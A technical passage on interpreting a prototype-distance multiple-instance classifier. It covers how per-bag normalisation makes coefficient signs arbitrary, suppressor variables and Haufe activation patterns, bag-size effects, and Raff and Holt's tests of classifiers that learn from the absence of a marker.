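The benchmark tests did use normalisation, which may partly explain why small models did badly on the second musk data set. With two prototypes, the classifier could only tell which was nearer. With four, the normalised distances vary in just two dimensions, and with ten they vary in eight.

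### Adding a constant to every coefficient changes nothing

For any number of prototypes, the normalised distances of a bag sum to zero. If we add the same constant c to every coefficient, the score becomes

$$\beta_0 + \sum_d (\beta_d + c)\,\psi_d = \beta_0 + \sum_d \beta_d \psi_d + c \sum_d \psi_d ,$$

and the last term is zero. The coefficients (−3, −2, −1), (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 3) therefore describe exactly the same classifier. All three prototypes count for the label in the first version and against it in the last, if we interpret the signs in the usual way.

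Each bag's probability is the same under all these versions, so they fit the training data equally well and differ only in the penalty on coefficients, λ_w Σ|β_d|. Suppose that more than half the coefficients are positive. Subtracting the same small amount from every coefficient reduces the absolute value of each positive one by that amount and raises the absolute value of each of the others by at most that amount. The positive ones are in the majority, so the penalty falls, which means the original coefficients weren't optimal. The same argument rules out a majority of negative coefficients.

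At the optimum, then, zero is a median of the coefficients, so at most half can be positive and at most half negative, whatever the data. With an odd number of prototypes, at least one coefficient must be exactly zero. In the example, the penalty is proportional to 6 for (−3, −2, −1) and to 2 for (−1, 0, 1), so the second version is optimal.

If the three prototypes showed three kinds of tumour, each of which should count towards a malignant label, the optimal coefficients would make one appear to be evidence for malignancy, one irrelevant and one evidence against it. This ranking may be sensible, since the third kind might be a weaker indicator of malignancy than the first. But a pathologist who read each coefficient's sign on its own would conclude that the third kind is reassuring.

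For given prototypes, the classification loss is the same for every shift, so only the weak penalty favours one shift over another. If training stops before reaching the optimum, the signs can partly reflect the coefficients' random starting values.

With two prototypes, even the penalty doesn't determine a unique pair of coefficients. The pairs (0.687, 0), (0.328, −0.359) and (0, −0.687) all give the same predictions and penalty. The two normalised distances are always opposites, so the gradients of the classification loss with respect to the two coefficients are too. Once the coefficients have opposite signs, the penalty also pushes them in opposite directions by equal amounts. Adam, the training algorithm in both papers, then changes them by nearly equal and opposite steps, so their sum hardly changes. If the digit model used normalisation without a gain, the difference between 0.359 and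 0.328 therefore comes mostly from the random start, and doesn't show that resembling a 9 matters slightly more than resembling the left prototype.

### One distance changes all the others

The normalised distances also depend on one another. In this example, only the third raw distance changes:

| Raw distances | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalised distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 6, 10) | 6 | 3.27 | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) |
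| (2, 6, 3) | 3.67 | 1.70 | (−0.98, 1.37, −0.39) |

The bag is as close to the first prototype as before, but its first normalised distance moves from −1.22 to −0.98. The second normalised distance changes more, from average to well above average. A program that reports β_dψ_d as each prototype's contribution would therefore report new contributions for both prototypes, although their matches have not changed.

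We can write the score in terms of the raw distances to see where this comes from. If β̄ is the mean of the coefficients, then

$$z = \beta_0 + \frac{1}{s(X)} \sum_d (\beta_d - \bar\beta)\, \varphi_d(X) .$$

Subtracting the bag's mean distance has the same effect as subtracting β̄ from every coefficient, and β̄ is the same for all bags. Dividing by s(X) is a bigger problem because s(X) changes whenever any distance changes.

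Normalisation can even reverse the meaning of a coefficient's sign. With coefficients of (−1, 0, 3), which satisfy the median condition, and an intercept of zero, a bag with distances (2, 6, 10) scores 4.90. Suppose the bag moves away from the first prototype, so that its distances become (3, 6, 10). The first coefficient is negative, so the score should fall, but it rises to 5.00. The distances are now less spread out, which raises the normalised third distance. Multiplied by its coefficient of 3, that increase outweighs the loss from the first. On raw distances, the same move would lower the score by 1.

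Researchers who study language models have the same difficulty, because those models apply layer normalisation at many points. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) explains that the subtraction of the mean can be absorbed into neighbouring parts of the model, and that analysts often treat the scale s as fixed. In the example above, an analyst who treated s as fixed would predict that the score falls by 0.51, but it rises by 0.10.

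*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports how removing normalisation affects the accuracy of such explanations. The researchers removed it from GPT-2 language models one layer at a time while continuing to train them. The error of a method that estimates each component's direct contribution to the model's output then fell from 50% to 0%. A second method, which estimates the effect of replacing a component's activity, didn't improve, although earlier researchers had expected it to.

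### Scaling with fixed numbers instead

The prototype-distance classifier is small enough to retrain without per-bag normalisation. Its scale problem has a simpler solution, which is to standardise each prototype's distance over the training bags:

$$\varphi_d'(X) = \frac{\varphi_d(X) - \mu_d}{\sigma_d} ,$$

where μ_d and σ_d are the mean and standard deviation of the distance to prototype d over all training bags. These numbers are the same for every bag, so the exact interpretation holds again, with a coefficient of β_d/σ_d on the raw distance. The prototypes move during training, so the program has to update μ_d and σ_d as it goes and fix them at the end. Batch normalisation, a common technique in neural networks, works in a similar way.

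The choice of scale still affects the coefficients through the penalty. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (2025) shows this for binary features, especially when one value is rare. Distances to a prototype of a rare tumour behave similarly. In the earlier example, such a prototype had the same standardised coefficient as a more ordinary one, so both receive the same penalty when we divide distances by their standard deviation. But distances to the rare-tumour prototype range over five units, and those to the other over only one. If we divide by the range instead, the coefficients become −5 and −1, so the rare-tumour prototype receives five times the penalty and is more likely to drop out of the model.

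Fixed scaling also loses one benefit of per-bag normalisation, bounded scores. With prototypes at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and coefficients of 1 and −0.8, a bag whose only instance is (3, 100) has a raw score of about 20, which is a probability near 100%. Normalisation reduces the score to 1.8, a probability of 86%. An instance exactly at (4, 0) gets the same 86%, because normalisation gives the tiny difference between the distant bag's two distances, 100.04 and 100.01, as much weight as a perfect match. Neither version handles the distant bag well, and a similarity that levels off with distance would suit it better.

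Neither paper compares the accuracy of the classifier with per-bag normalisation and with fixed scaling, so the cost of switching is unknown.

### Explaining a model that already uses normalisation

If retraining isn't possible, a user can report differences between coefficients, which stay the same when we add a constant to every coefficient. For the digit model, the only meaningful number besides the intercept would be the gap of 0.687. A correct explanation would be that the score is 0.687 above the intercept when the bag's best match to the 9-like prototype is closer than its best match to the other prototype, and 0.687 below it otherwise.

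Subtracting the mean from each coefficient is easier than comparing all 45 pairs of the ten prototypes. The coefficients (−3, −2, −1) and (1, 2, 3) both become (−1, 0, 1), which describes each prototype relative to the average. A negative value means that a close match to that prototype counts for the label more than an equally close match to an average prototype would, as long as the spread of the distances stays the same.

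Centred coefficients still can't predict the effect of changing one distance, because the spread usually changes too. In the example with coefficients (−1, 0, 3), the first centred coefficient is −1.67, even though moving away from the first prototype raised the score. To explain an individual bag's score, a program should therefore change the distance, normalise all the distances again and report the new score.

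## Correlated distances, bag size and misleading coefficients

Even without per-bag normalisation, a coefficient that describes the classifier exactly may be poor evidence about the label. A bag's distances to different prototypes tend to rise and fall together, and an accurate classifier can give one prototype a large coefficient only because its distance helps to correct the distance to another.

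### A prototype that cancels noise

Suppose that prototype p_1 shows tumour tissue and p_2 shows ordinary tissue that every slide contains. Poor staining moves all the patches of a slide away from both prototypes. Let y be 1 for malignant slides and −1 for benign ones, and let n be the effect of the staining, which has variance 1 and is independent of the label. After subtracting their averages, the two minimum distances are

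$$d_1 = -y + n , \qquad d_2 = n .$$

Coefficients of −1 and +1 give the score

$$z = -d_1 + d_2 = y - n + n = y ,$$

which classifies every slide correctly. If n has a normal distribution, the best rule using d_1 alone is right for 84% of slides, and d_2 alone is no better than guessing.

Because the coefficient on d_2 is +1, a close match to ordinary tissue lowers the classifier's malignancy score. But malignant and benign slides have exactly the same distribution of distances to p_2, so a pathologist would be wrong to conclude from the coefficient that malignant slides contain less ordinary tissue.

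A feature like d_2 is a suppressor. It is unrelated to the label but gets a non-zero coefficient because it cancels noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally changes with age, so a model may use age to identify unusual readings.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe the problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A classifier that detects the response to a stimulus may subtract the activity recorded just before the stimulus. The earlier recording then gets a large weight, although it contains no information about the response. In another example, the optimal classifier gives an uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

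These weights aren't mistakes that more data would fix. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, analyse two features of which only the first is related to the label. If the noise in the two features has standard deviations s_1 and s_2 and correlation c, the weights of the best linear classifier satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2} ,$$

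so the suppressor has zero weight only if the noise is uncorrelated. Distances from the same bag are usually positively correlated, which gives a suppressor the opposite sign to the prototype it corrects. With negatively correlated noise, the signs are the same. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* has an example in which head movement lowers one brain measurement and raises another, and both get a weight of +1.

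*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that such examples refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. That goes a little too far for the prototype-distance classifier, because its coefficients still correctly describe how it computes its output, even though they are not a reliable guide to relationships in the data.

### Haufe's transformation

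Haufe and colleagues propose a correction that reverses the direction of the question. The coefficients combine the distances into a score. The correction instead asks how each distance changes, on average, when the score rises by one. The answers form what they call an activation pattern. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the distances and β the list of coefficients, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\varphi, z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)} = \frac{\Sigma \beta}{\mathrm{Var}(z)} .$$

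In the staining example, d_1 has variance 2, d_2 has variance 1 and their covariance is 1, so

$$\Sigma\beta = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The score has variance 1, so this is also the pattern. Malignant slides are closer to the tumour prototype, and the distance to ordinary tissue is unrelated to the score.

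The formula follows from writing the distances, with their averages subtracted, as φ = az + ε, assuming that the remainder ε is uncorrelated with the score z, and taking the covariance of both sides with z. Haufe and colleagues prove that exactly one such pattern a exists for any linear model. For a model with several scores, they multiply by the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix instead of dividing by a single variance.

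If the distances are uncorrelated, the formula reduces each entry of the pattern to its coefficient times that distance's variance, divided by Var(z). We can then read the signs directly from the coefficients, and the relative sizes too if the distances have equal variances.

To test the transformation, Haufe and colleagues generated 100 data sets with 64 channels on an 8-by-8 grid. The signal appeared in two corners. A much stronger distractor overlapped it in one of them and also appeared in a third corner, where there was no signal. They then measured how well each method recovered the true pattern of the signal:

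| Method | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Logistic regression weights, absolute-value (L1) penalty | 0.65 |
| Logistic regression weights, squared (L2) penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 |
| Activation patterns, and covariance of each channel with the label | 0.96–0.99 |

The L1 penalty, which the prototype-distance classifier also uses, produced fewer non-zero weights but did not make the remaining weights reliable. All the methods that read weights directly gave large weights to the third corner.

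The table also shows that a much simpler method did just as well. Haufe and colleagues prove that, for a model fitted by least squares, the pattern is proportional to each feature's covariance with the label, which can be computed without a classifier. For logistic regression, the two can differ. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) argue in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* that using the true label instead of the model's output would explain the task rather than the model.

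The difference matters when the classifier is imperfect. Suppose the penalty holds the second coefficient in the staining example at 0.5. The score is then y − 0.5n, and the pattern becomes (−1.2, −0.4). The entry for d_2 is no longer zero, because well-stained slides now get higher scores, and its sign is opposite to the coefficient's. The covariance of d_2 with the label is still zero. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

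### Later work on suppressors

One possible remedy is to remove the correlations before training. Clark and colleagues tested five ways of doing this, together with 16 explanation methods, on small images where the correct explanation was known. In their two-feature problem, only one technique removed the suppressor's weight, by replacing each feature with the part that the other features can't predict. They warn that this success won't carry over to more features, and on the images the technique was among the least effective. Three others made explanations almost as good, on average, as those for uncorrelated backgrounds, but not for every explanation method. Decorrelating prototype distances would also mix several prototypes into each new feature, making the features harder to interpret.

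Other researchers have extended activation patterns beyond linear models. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) does this for additive models, which replace each weighted feature with a curve. Gjølbye and colleagues approximate a non-linear model with a linear one near the case they want to explain, then compute a pattern from training examples close to that case. Their method gave better explanations than its main competitors on artificial images, although simple edge detectors matched or beat it in one setting. It needs enough similar training examples, and 100 bags may be too few.

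Per-bag normalisation makes a prototype-distance classifier's score non-linear in the raw distances. A simpler option for a classifier that already uses it is to compute the covariance between the raw distances and the scores, as *Translating phenotypic prediction models from big to small anatomical MRI data* does with brain images and the predictions of a model built on a neural network. This captures only the linear part of the relation.

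Martin and Haufe (2026) object in *cc-Shapley* that many remedies amount to relating each feature to the label separately, and so miss information that exists only in combinations of features. As printed, their example doesn't quite work. The label is the product of two features, each 0 or 1, so each feature is related to the label on its own. A label that is positive when exactly one of the features is 1 would work.

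This objection matters less for a linear classifier with fixed prototypes. If every distance has the same average in positive and negative bags, the cross-entropy loss has zero slope when all the coefficients are zero. Because the loss is convex, zero coefficients are then optimal, and the classifier can't use the distances. So if the classifier does use them, at least one distance must have a different average in positive and negative bags.

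Martin and Haufe instead propose using knowledge of what causes what. In their main example, blood glucose depends on both diabetes and breakfast:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U ,$$

where C is the carbohydrate eaten, Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and U is noise with standard deviation 10. The log-odds of diabetes then rise by 0.4 per unit of glucose and fall by 0.16 per unit of carbohydrate. A large breakfast doesn't protect against diabetes, but it does provide another explanation for high glucose. Their method calculates what would happen if someone set the glucose level directly, which removes the false association with breakfast. The activation pattern also gives carbohydrate a value of zero here.

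The causal method requires a diagram of which variables affect which others. To draw one for the slides, a user would have to know that staining affects both distances and that the tumour affects only the first. But a user who knows this already understands what the second prototype does.

Misreading a suppressor can lead to the wrong repair. *Feature salience* (2026) discusses a watermark that is unrelated to the label but covers informative pixels, so the model learns to subtract it. Unlike the pen marks in the earlier examples, the watermark is only a nuisance, and the model may do just as well on images without it. But an explanation that highlights the watermark looks like evidence that the model is using a shortcut.

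### Duplicate prototypes trade weight

Correlation causes a different problem when the distances to two prototypes are nearly the same. Suppose p_1 and p_2 are 0.1 apart, so a bag's distances to them differ by at most 0.1. Changing their coefficients from (−1, −1) to (+1, −3) changes the score by 2(φ_1 − φ_2), which is at most 0.2 in either direction. A bag with a probability of 90% stays between 88% and 92%, even though the sign of p_1's coefficient has flipped.

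The L1 penalty rules out this version because its penalty is twice the original's. It doesn't discourage duplicates, though, so (−1, −1), (−2, 0) and (0, −2) remain about equally good. If one distance varies 5% more than the other, a coefficient of −1.9 on it has about the same effect as −2 on the other. The penalty then favours the prototype with the larger scale, whether or not it is easier to recognise. A squared penalty would split the weight about equally and keep both prototypes in the model.

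Duplicate prototypes are common in at least one related network, ProtoPNet, the bird-recognition network described earlier. Lin and Wright (2026) show in *Diverse by Design* that it can use six of a species' ten prototypes on nearly identical wing patterns. Their own network assigns each prototype to a separate attention component. Its best version scored 0.427, against 0.152 for ProtoPNet, on a scale where 1 means distinct prototypes spread evenly over the parts of the bird. Accuracy also rose from 76.1% to 81.7%, but that version had several other changes, including training that discourages prototypes of the background.

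### Equally accurate models with different explanations

The same trade happens more weakly between prototypes that are merely correlated. Suppose that two standardised distances have correlation ρ, and let h be the average of p(1 − p) over the bags, where p is the predicted probability. Near the best coefficients, the average loss increases by roughly

$$h(1-\rho)\,t^2 \ \text{ for a change of } (t, -t) , \qquad h(1+\rho)\,t^2 \ \text{ for a change of } (t, t) .$$

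If h is 0.15 and we accept an increase of 0.01 in the loss, then at a correlation of 0.9 each coefficient can move by 0.82 if they move in opposite directions, but by only 0.19 if they move in the same direction. At a correlation of 0.99, they can move by 2.6 in opposite directions. The training data therefore determine the sum of the coefficients well, but not their difference. A Rashomon set is the set of all models that are nearly as good as the best one. If a coefficient is positive in some of these models and negative in others, the training data don't support an explanation that relies on its sign.

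This calculation holds the prototypes fixed, which makes the training problem convex. The coefficients can then vary only along nearly flat directions like the one above. When training also moves the prototypes, two random starts can end with different prototypes as well as different coefficients.

Sivrikaya and colleagues repeated ten-fold cross-validation five times, which gave 50 models per data set, each starting from random prototypes. They report the average AUC but not how much the prototypes or coefficients varied, which they could have measured from these models. The average AUC could be high even if each model gave a different explanation.

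The best evidence here on instability comes from work on brain recordings. Haufe and colleagues found that weights varied much more than patterns across simulated data sets in which the noise also changed. They add that in practice, recordings of one person in a single session often produce considerably different weights but fairly stable patterns. *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding* (Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues, 2017) lists high dimensionality and correlated features among the reasons such weights are hard to interpret. The prototype-distance classifier has far fewer features than these models, which should help with the first problem, but using ten prototypes doesn't remove the correlations.

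### Large bags are closer to everything

Bag size can make distances correlated even when the prototypes have nothing in common, because extra instances can lower a bag's minimum distances but never raise them. Suppose that the distances from a prototype to the K instances of a bag are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The minimum exceeds t only if all K distances do, so its expected value is

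$$\int_0^1 (1-t)^K \, dt = \frac{1}{K+1} .$$

This is 0.5 for one instance and 0.01 for 99. Uniform distances exaggerate the effect, because in a space with many features few instances lie very close to any given point. If instances are spread evenly through a ten-dimensional ball around the prototype, the expected minimum falls more slowly:

| Instances in the bag | Uniform distances | Ten-dimensional ball |
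|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 1,044 | 0.001 | 0.47 |

The first and last rows match the smallest and largest bags in the second musk data set. Bag sizes vary less in other benchmarks, with 2 to 13 instances per bag in the Corel photographs and 21 to 40 in the breast cancer data.

A classifier can reach a high AUC from bag size alone. Suppose that all instances come from the same distribution, but positive bags contain 99 of them and negative bags contain nine. The classifier uses a single prototype, placed anywhere, with a negative coefficient. Between a positive bag and a negative one, each of the 108 instances is equally likely to be the closest to the prototype, so the positive bag scores higher with probability 99/108. The AUC is therefore 0.917, whatever the number of dimensions. A user would read the coefficient as "positive bags contain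 something like this prototype", although the classifier has only learned that positive bags are larger.

Bag size is sometimes relevant. The size of a molecule's bag partly reflects its flexibility, which might affect whether it binds. A slide with more tissue produces more patches, perhaps because the surgeon removed a larger tumour. Even then, the prototype is a misleading way to present the evidence, because almost any other prototype would have worked as well.

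If bag size is unrelated to the label, it can have the same effect as the staining in the first example. Large bags are closer to both the tumour prototype and the ordinary one, so the classifier can use the distance to the ordinary prototype to correct the tumour distance for size. The ordinary prototype then gets a positive coefficient even though the distance to it is not itself evidence about the label.

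The effect should be weaker in real bags than in these calculations, because instances in the same bag often resemble each other. For example, adding another shape of a molecule to a bag that already holds many similar ones changes the minimum distance little. Per-bag normalisation removes any change that is the same for all prototypes, but not one that affects some prototypes more than others. Averaging the distances instead of taking the minimum removes the effect on the expected value, but loses the simple interpretation.

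### Checking a coefficient

No single check detects all these problems. The table gives the results that we would expect from four of them:

| What the prototype does | Activation pattern | Refit on resampled bags | Remove it and refit | Make bags the same size and refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provides separate evidence | Same sign as the coefficient | Stable | Accuracy falls | Coefficient remains |
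| Acts as a suppressor | Near zero | Often stable | Accuracy falls | Remains, unless it corrects for size |
| Duplicates another prototype | Same sign for both | Unstable | Little change | Still unstable |
| Stands for bag size | Same sign as the coefficient | Stable | Accuracy falls, unless others also stand for size | Coefficient shrinks towards zero |

Activation patterns are the easiest check to run, since they require only the distances and scores of a set of bags. They are the best way to find suppressors but can't detect a bag-size effect, because a difference in bag size between the classes creates a real association with the label. They also give similar values to two duplicates even if the classifier uses only one of them. Small values are uncertain, because with 102 bags two unrelated quantities can easily have a correlation of 0.2 in either direction. The sign may also need care,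 since *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* considered it open to arbitrary influences and interpreted only the magnitude of its patterns.

To resample, the program draws whole bags with replacement until it has as many as in the original data, refits the classifier, and repeats this perhaps 100 times. If the prototypes stay fixed, the spread of each coefficient shows how well the data determine it. If training also moves the prototypes, the program must first match them between runs, for example by pairing prototypes whose distances are most correlated over the same bags. For groups of duplicate prototypes, the sum of their coefficients is a sensible figure to report.

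A stable coefficient can still be misleading. In the simulations by Haufe and colleagues, the false weights in the third corner were so consistent across data sets that they would have passed a significance test. Combining resampling with patterns is therefore better, as *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* does by averaging patterns over 40 splits of the data.

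Removing a prototype and refitting the coefficients measures how much the classifier's accuracy depends on it. In the staining example, removing the ordinary-tissue prototype lowers accuracy from 100% to 84%, so the prototype is useful even though it is not evidence for the class. Removing one of two duplicate prototypes barely changes accuracy, so a user who tests them one at a time may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Removing highly correlated prototypes together avoids this mistake.

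To check for a size effect, a user can first see how well the number of instances alone predicts the label. If the AUC is well above 0.5, the next step is to compare bags at equal size. There is no need to draw random samples for this. If a bag's distances to a prototype, in increasing order, are δ_1 to δ_K, the average minimum over all possible samples of m instances is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K-m+1} \delta_j \, \binom{K-j}{m-1} \Big/ \binom{K}{m} .$$

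For distances of 1, 2 and 6 and samples of two, the formula gives 4/3. In the example with bags of 99 and nine instances, the AUC would return to about 0.5 if the program drew one sample of nine instances from each bag. The averages in the formula have the same expected value in both classes, but they vary less in the larger bags.

Sampling the same number of instances from every bag can leave out the one that determines the label. If a malignant image has a single tumour patch among 672, a sample of 100 patches has only a 15% chance of including it. Accuracy can then fall even if the classifier never relied on bag size. The sample also can't be larger than the smallest bag, which for the second musk data set would mean one instance per bag. To sample more, a user would have to exclude the molecules with the fewest instances or compare only bags of similar size. Either option would leave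 little data, because the set has only 102 bags.

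## When the absence of something counts as evidence

A positive coefficient on a minimum distance raises a bag's score when the bag contains nothing like the prototype. Training can produce such a coefficient when the prototype helps cancel the effect of staining or correct for bag size. Adding an instance to a bag can then lower its score through this term but never raise it, because the minimum distance can only shrink or stay the same. Whether this is acceptable depends on the rule that connects instances to labels.

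### A harmless instance that changes the prediction

Take bag A, whose minimum distances are 1 and 3.16, with an intercept of 1 and coefficients of −1 and +0.5. Suppose that p_1 shows tumour tissue and p_2 shows ordinary tissue. Now add the instance (4, 0), which lies exactly on p_2. It is four units from p_1, so the distance to p_1 stays at 1, but the distance to p_2 falls to 0:

$$z_{\text{before}} = 1 - 1 + 0.5 \times 3.16 = 1.58 , \qquad z_{\text{after}} = 1 - 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0 .$$

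The probability drops from 0.83 to 0.50, although the instance that resembles the tumour prototype is still in the bag. Under the standard assumption this should not happen, because adding an instance can turn a negative bag positive but never the reverse. The digit model for detecting a 9 has a coefficient of this kind (+0.328), even though the label depends only on whether the bag contains a 9.

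We can calculate how vulnerable each bag is. No distance can fall below zero, so added instances can lower a bag's score by at most

$$\sum_{d:\, \beta_d > 0} \beta_d \, \varphi_d(X) .$$

For bag A, this is 1.58, its whole score. A bag with distances of 0.2 and 3.16 scores 2.38, so its score stays at 0.8 or above whatever instances anyone adds.

This matters most when someone wants to change the prediction. Raff and Holt describe "good word" attacks, in which an attacker adds harmless content to something malicious so that a filter lets it through. These attacks have worked against commercial anti-virus software. Some malware detectors therefore treat features only as evidence of malice.

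### A test with a misleading marker

Raff and Holt built a test of whether a classifier learns from absence. Each instance is a list of 16 random numbers. All bags contain background instances, whose numbers have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Positive bags also contain between one and four positive instances, whose numbers have either a higher mean (1) or a larger variance (3). To catch a classifier that learns from absence, they add a marker, an instance whose numbers are all close to −10. Every negative training bag contains a marker, and no positive training bag does. Among the test bags, only positive ones contain a marker.

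Two rules fit the training bags. The intended rule is that a bag is positive if it contains a positive instance. The other is that a bag is positive if the marker is missing. This second rule is easier to learn because the marker is so far from everything else, but it violates the standard assumption.

A classifier fails if its AUC is above 0.5 on the training bags and below 0.5 on the test bags. An AUC far below 0.5 means that it ranks the test bags backwards. Raff and Holt trained each neural network on 100,000 bags and tested it on 10,000:

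| Classifier | Type | Training AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | Takes the highest instance score | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| CausalMIL | Infers a label for each instance | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| MI-Net | Final layer uses all instances without constraints | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| MIL-Pooling | Pooling network of Ilse and colleagues, the basis of attention pooling | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Tran-MIL | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.000 |
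| GNN-MIL | Graph neural network | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Hopfield | Hopfield network | 0.495 | 0.488 |

An AUC of 0.000 means every positive test bag scored below every negative one. Raff and Holt count the Hopfield network as a fifth failure, but their own criterion requires a model to have learned the training task. The network didn't meet it, because its training AUC was below 0.5.

Dhrubo, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning*, attribute the failures to the layer that follows pooling. Nothing constrains this layer, so it can learn to treat some content as evidence that a bag is negative. With attention pooling, even a linear layer can do this, because a marker with a high attention weight and a very negative score of its own lowers the score of the whole bag. In mi-Net, a very low instance score has no effect because only the highest score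 counts.

### What passing and failing mean

Raff and Holt warn that their tests "are not certificates of correctness". For example, SIL, an older method, passed with a test AUC of 0.998 even though it ignores the standard assumption by design. MissSVM, which respects the assumption, also passed, but with an AUC of only 0.551 after training on just 200 bags because it was so slow.

A failure shows only that a type of classifier can learn from absence and does so when absence is the easiest signal. Real data rarely contain a marker that appears in every negative bag and no positive one, so a network of the same type trained on tissue slides may still rely on the tumour.

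High accuracy on ordinary benchmarks doesn't show whether a model counts the absence of something as evidence. *torchmil* (Castro-Macías, Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that includes Raff and Holt's test data, but it evaluates the library's 14 models only on the Camelyon16 breast cancer slides, where attention pooling has an AUC of 0.957 and the transformer 0.977. A misleading signal that occurs in both the training and test slides would raise these figures.

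Raff and Holt give two further tests for a rule that a positive bag must contain two different kinds of instance. One uses the marker again, and the other checks whether a classifier merely counts instances. In the counting test, negative training bags contain one or two copies of a single kind, while negative test bags contain 35 to 40. The pooling network solved the marker version perfectly but failed the counting version narrowly, with an AUC of 0.477. The transformer scored 0.000 on the marker version and 1.000 on the counting version.

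The networks that satisfy the standard assumption were not designed for this more general rule. mi-Net had an AUC of 0.000 on the marker version, but Raff and Holt report that removing the marker made no difference, and they attribute the result to overfitting. An AUC below 0.5 therefore doesn't always mean that a classifier has learned from absence, although they treat that as the only possible explanation in their proof for this test.

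### How the prototype-distance classifier would do

None of these studies tested the prototype-distance classifier, but we can work out much of its likely behavior from its form. It can learn the wrong rule, treating the absence of the marker as evidence that a bag is positive. This happens with a prototype at the marker's position, a coefficient of +1 and an intercept of −20. The nearest instance is about one unit away in negative training bags and nearly 40 units away in positive ones, so their scores are about −19 and +19. The scores swap in the test bags, so the AUC is 0.

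However, training might not find this rule. If a prototype starts among the background instances, its nearest neighbour is always one of them or a positive instance, so the marker affects neither the minimum distance nor the gradient. A prototype would have to start about halfway to the marker, or closer, for the marker to influence it.

The right rule is also hard to express with a few minimum distances, because the positive instances with a larger variance scatter in all directions. The classifier could therefore have an AUC near 0.5, like the Hopfield network, or fail completely, depending on where its prototypes start.

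If the program averages distances, as the pseudocode of Sivrikaya and colleagues does, it is much more likely to fail. Consider a prototype at the centre of the background and bags with ten background instances. Positive bags also contain one positive instance of each type:

| Bag | Average distance in training | Average distance in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| Positive | 4.3 | 7.1 |

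A classifier with a negative coefficient on average distance to the prototype separates the training bags but ranks the test bags backwards. It has learned that positive bags lack the marker, which would have raised their average distance. The negative sign is easy to misread because it seems to show that positive bags contain something like the prototype.

### Requiring every coefficient to be negative or zero

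With minimum distances, a constraint on the signs prevents this behaviour. If no coefficient is positive, extra instances can never lower the score. For a bag X′ made by adding instances to X,

$$\varphi_d(X') \le \varphi_d(X) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \beta_d \varphi_d(X') \ge \beta_d \varphi_d(X) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; z(X') \ge z(X) .$$

Harmless instances then cannot cancel the evidence for a positive label, but an attacker could still succeed by removing or altering the malicious instance.

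If the prototypes are all different and instances can lie anywhere, this constraint is also necessary. Suppose β_d is positive and a bag consists of one instance on each of the other prototypes. Adding an instance on p_d reduces φ_d to zero and leaves the other distances at zero, so the score goes down.

A classifier that satisfies the constraint can't fail the marker test if its training AUC is above 0.5. Positive test bags are positive training bags with a marker added, which can only raise their scores, and negative test bags are negative training bags with the marker removed, which can only lower their scores. The test AUC must therefore be at least as high as the training AUC, apart from random variation between samples. The same argument applies to the marker test that requires two kinds of instance.

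A program can enforce the constraint by resetting any positive coefficient to zero after each update, but the classification loss then stops moving that coefficient's prototype. Writing each coefficient as −e^θ and learning θ avoids this, but the penalty then cannot make a coefficient exactly zero.

The constraint only prevents instances from counting against a label, so it doesn't guarantee the whole standard assumption. The earlier score of 5 − φ_1 − φ_2 satisfies the constraint, but two rough matches together could make a bag positive when neither instance would alone.

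### Why per-bag normalisation breaks the guarantee

After per-bag normalisation, a sign constraint does not limit what the model can predict, because subtracting a large enough number from every coefficient makes them all negative without changing any prediction.

For example, if the intercept is 0 and the coefficients are −2 and −1, bag A's normalised distances of (−1, +1) give a score of 1 and a probability of 73%. Adding the instance (4, 0) changes the raw distances from (1, 3.16) to (1, 0) and the normalised ones to (+1, −1). The score falls to −1 and the probability to 27%, even though both coefficients are negative and neither raw distance has increased. With raw distances, the same coefficients would have raised the score by 3.16.

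Scaling each prototype's distance by fixed numbers keeps the guarantee, because it never reverses which of two distances is smaller. We could also normalise each instance's D distances separately, then take the minimum for each prototype. A new instance couldn't change the values of the others, so the constraint would work as before. However, this would exaggerate small differences between the distances of an instance that is far from every prototype, which could make it look like a good match to one of them.

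PIP-Net, an image classifier, uses a similar order of operations. As *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes it, the prototypes compete at each location in an image, and the network then keeps each prototype's strongest match.

### The price of the constraint

In the staining example, the constraint would reduce accuracy from 100% to 84%, because the best coefficient it allows for the ordinary-tissue prototype is zero.

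The constraint also prevents the classifier from correcting for bag size. Each extra patch of healthy tissue can raise a slide's score slightly but can't lower it, so large healthy slides will produce more false alarms than small ones.

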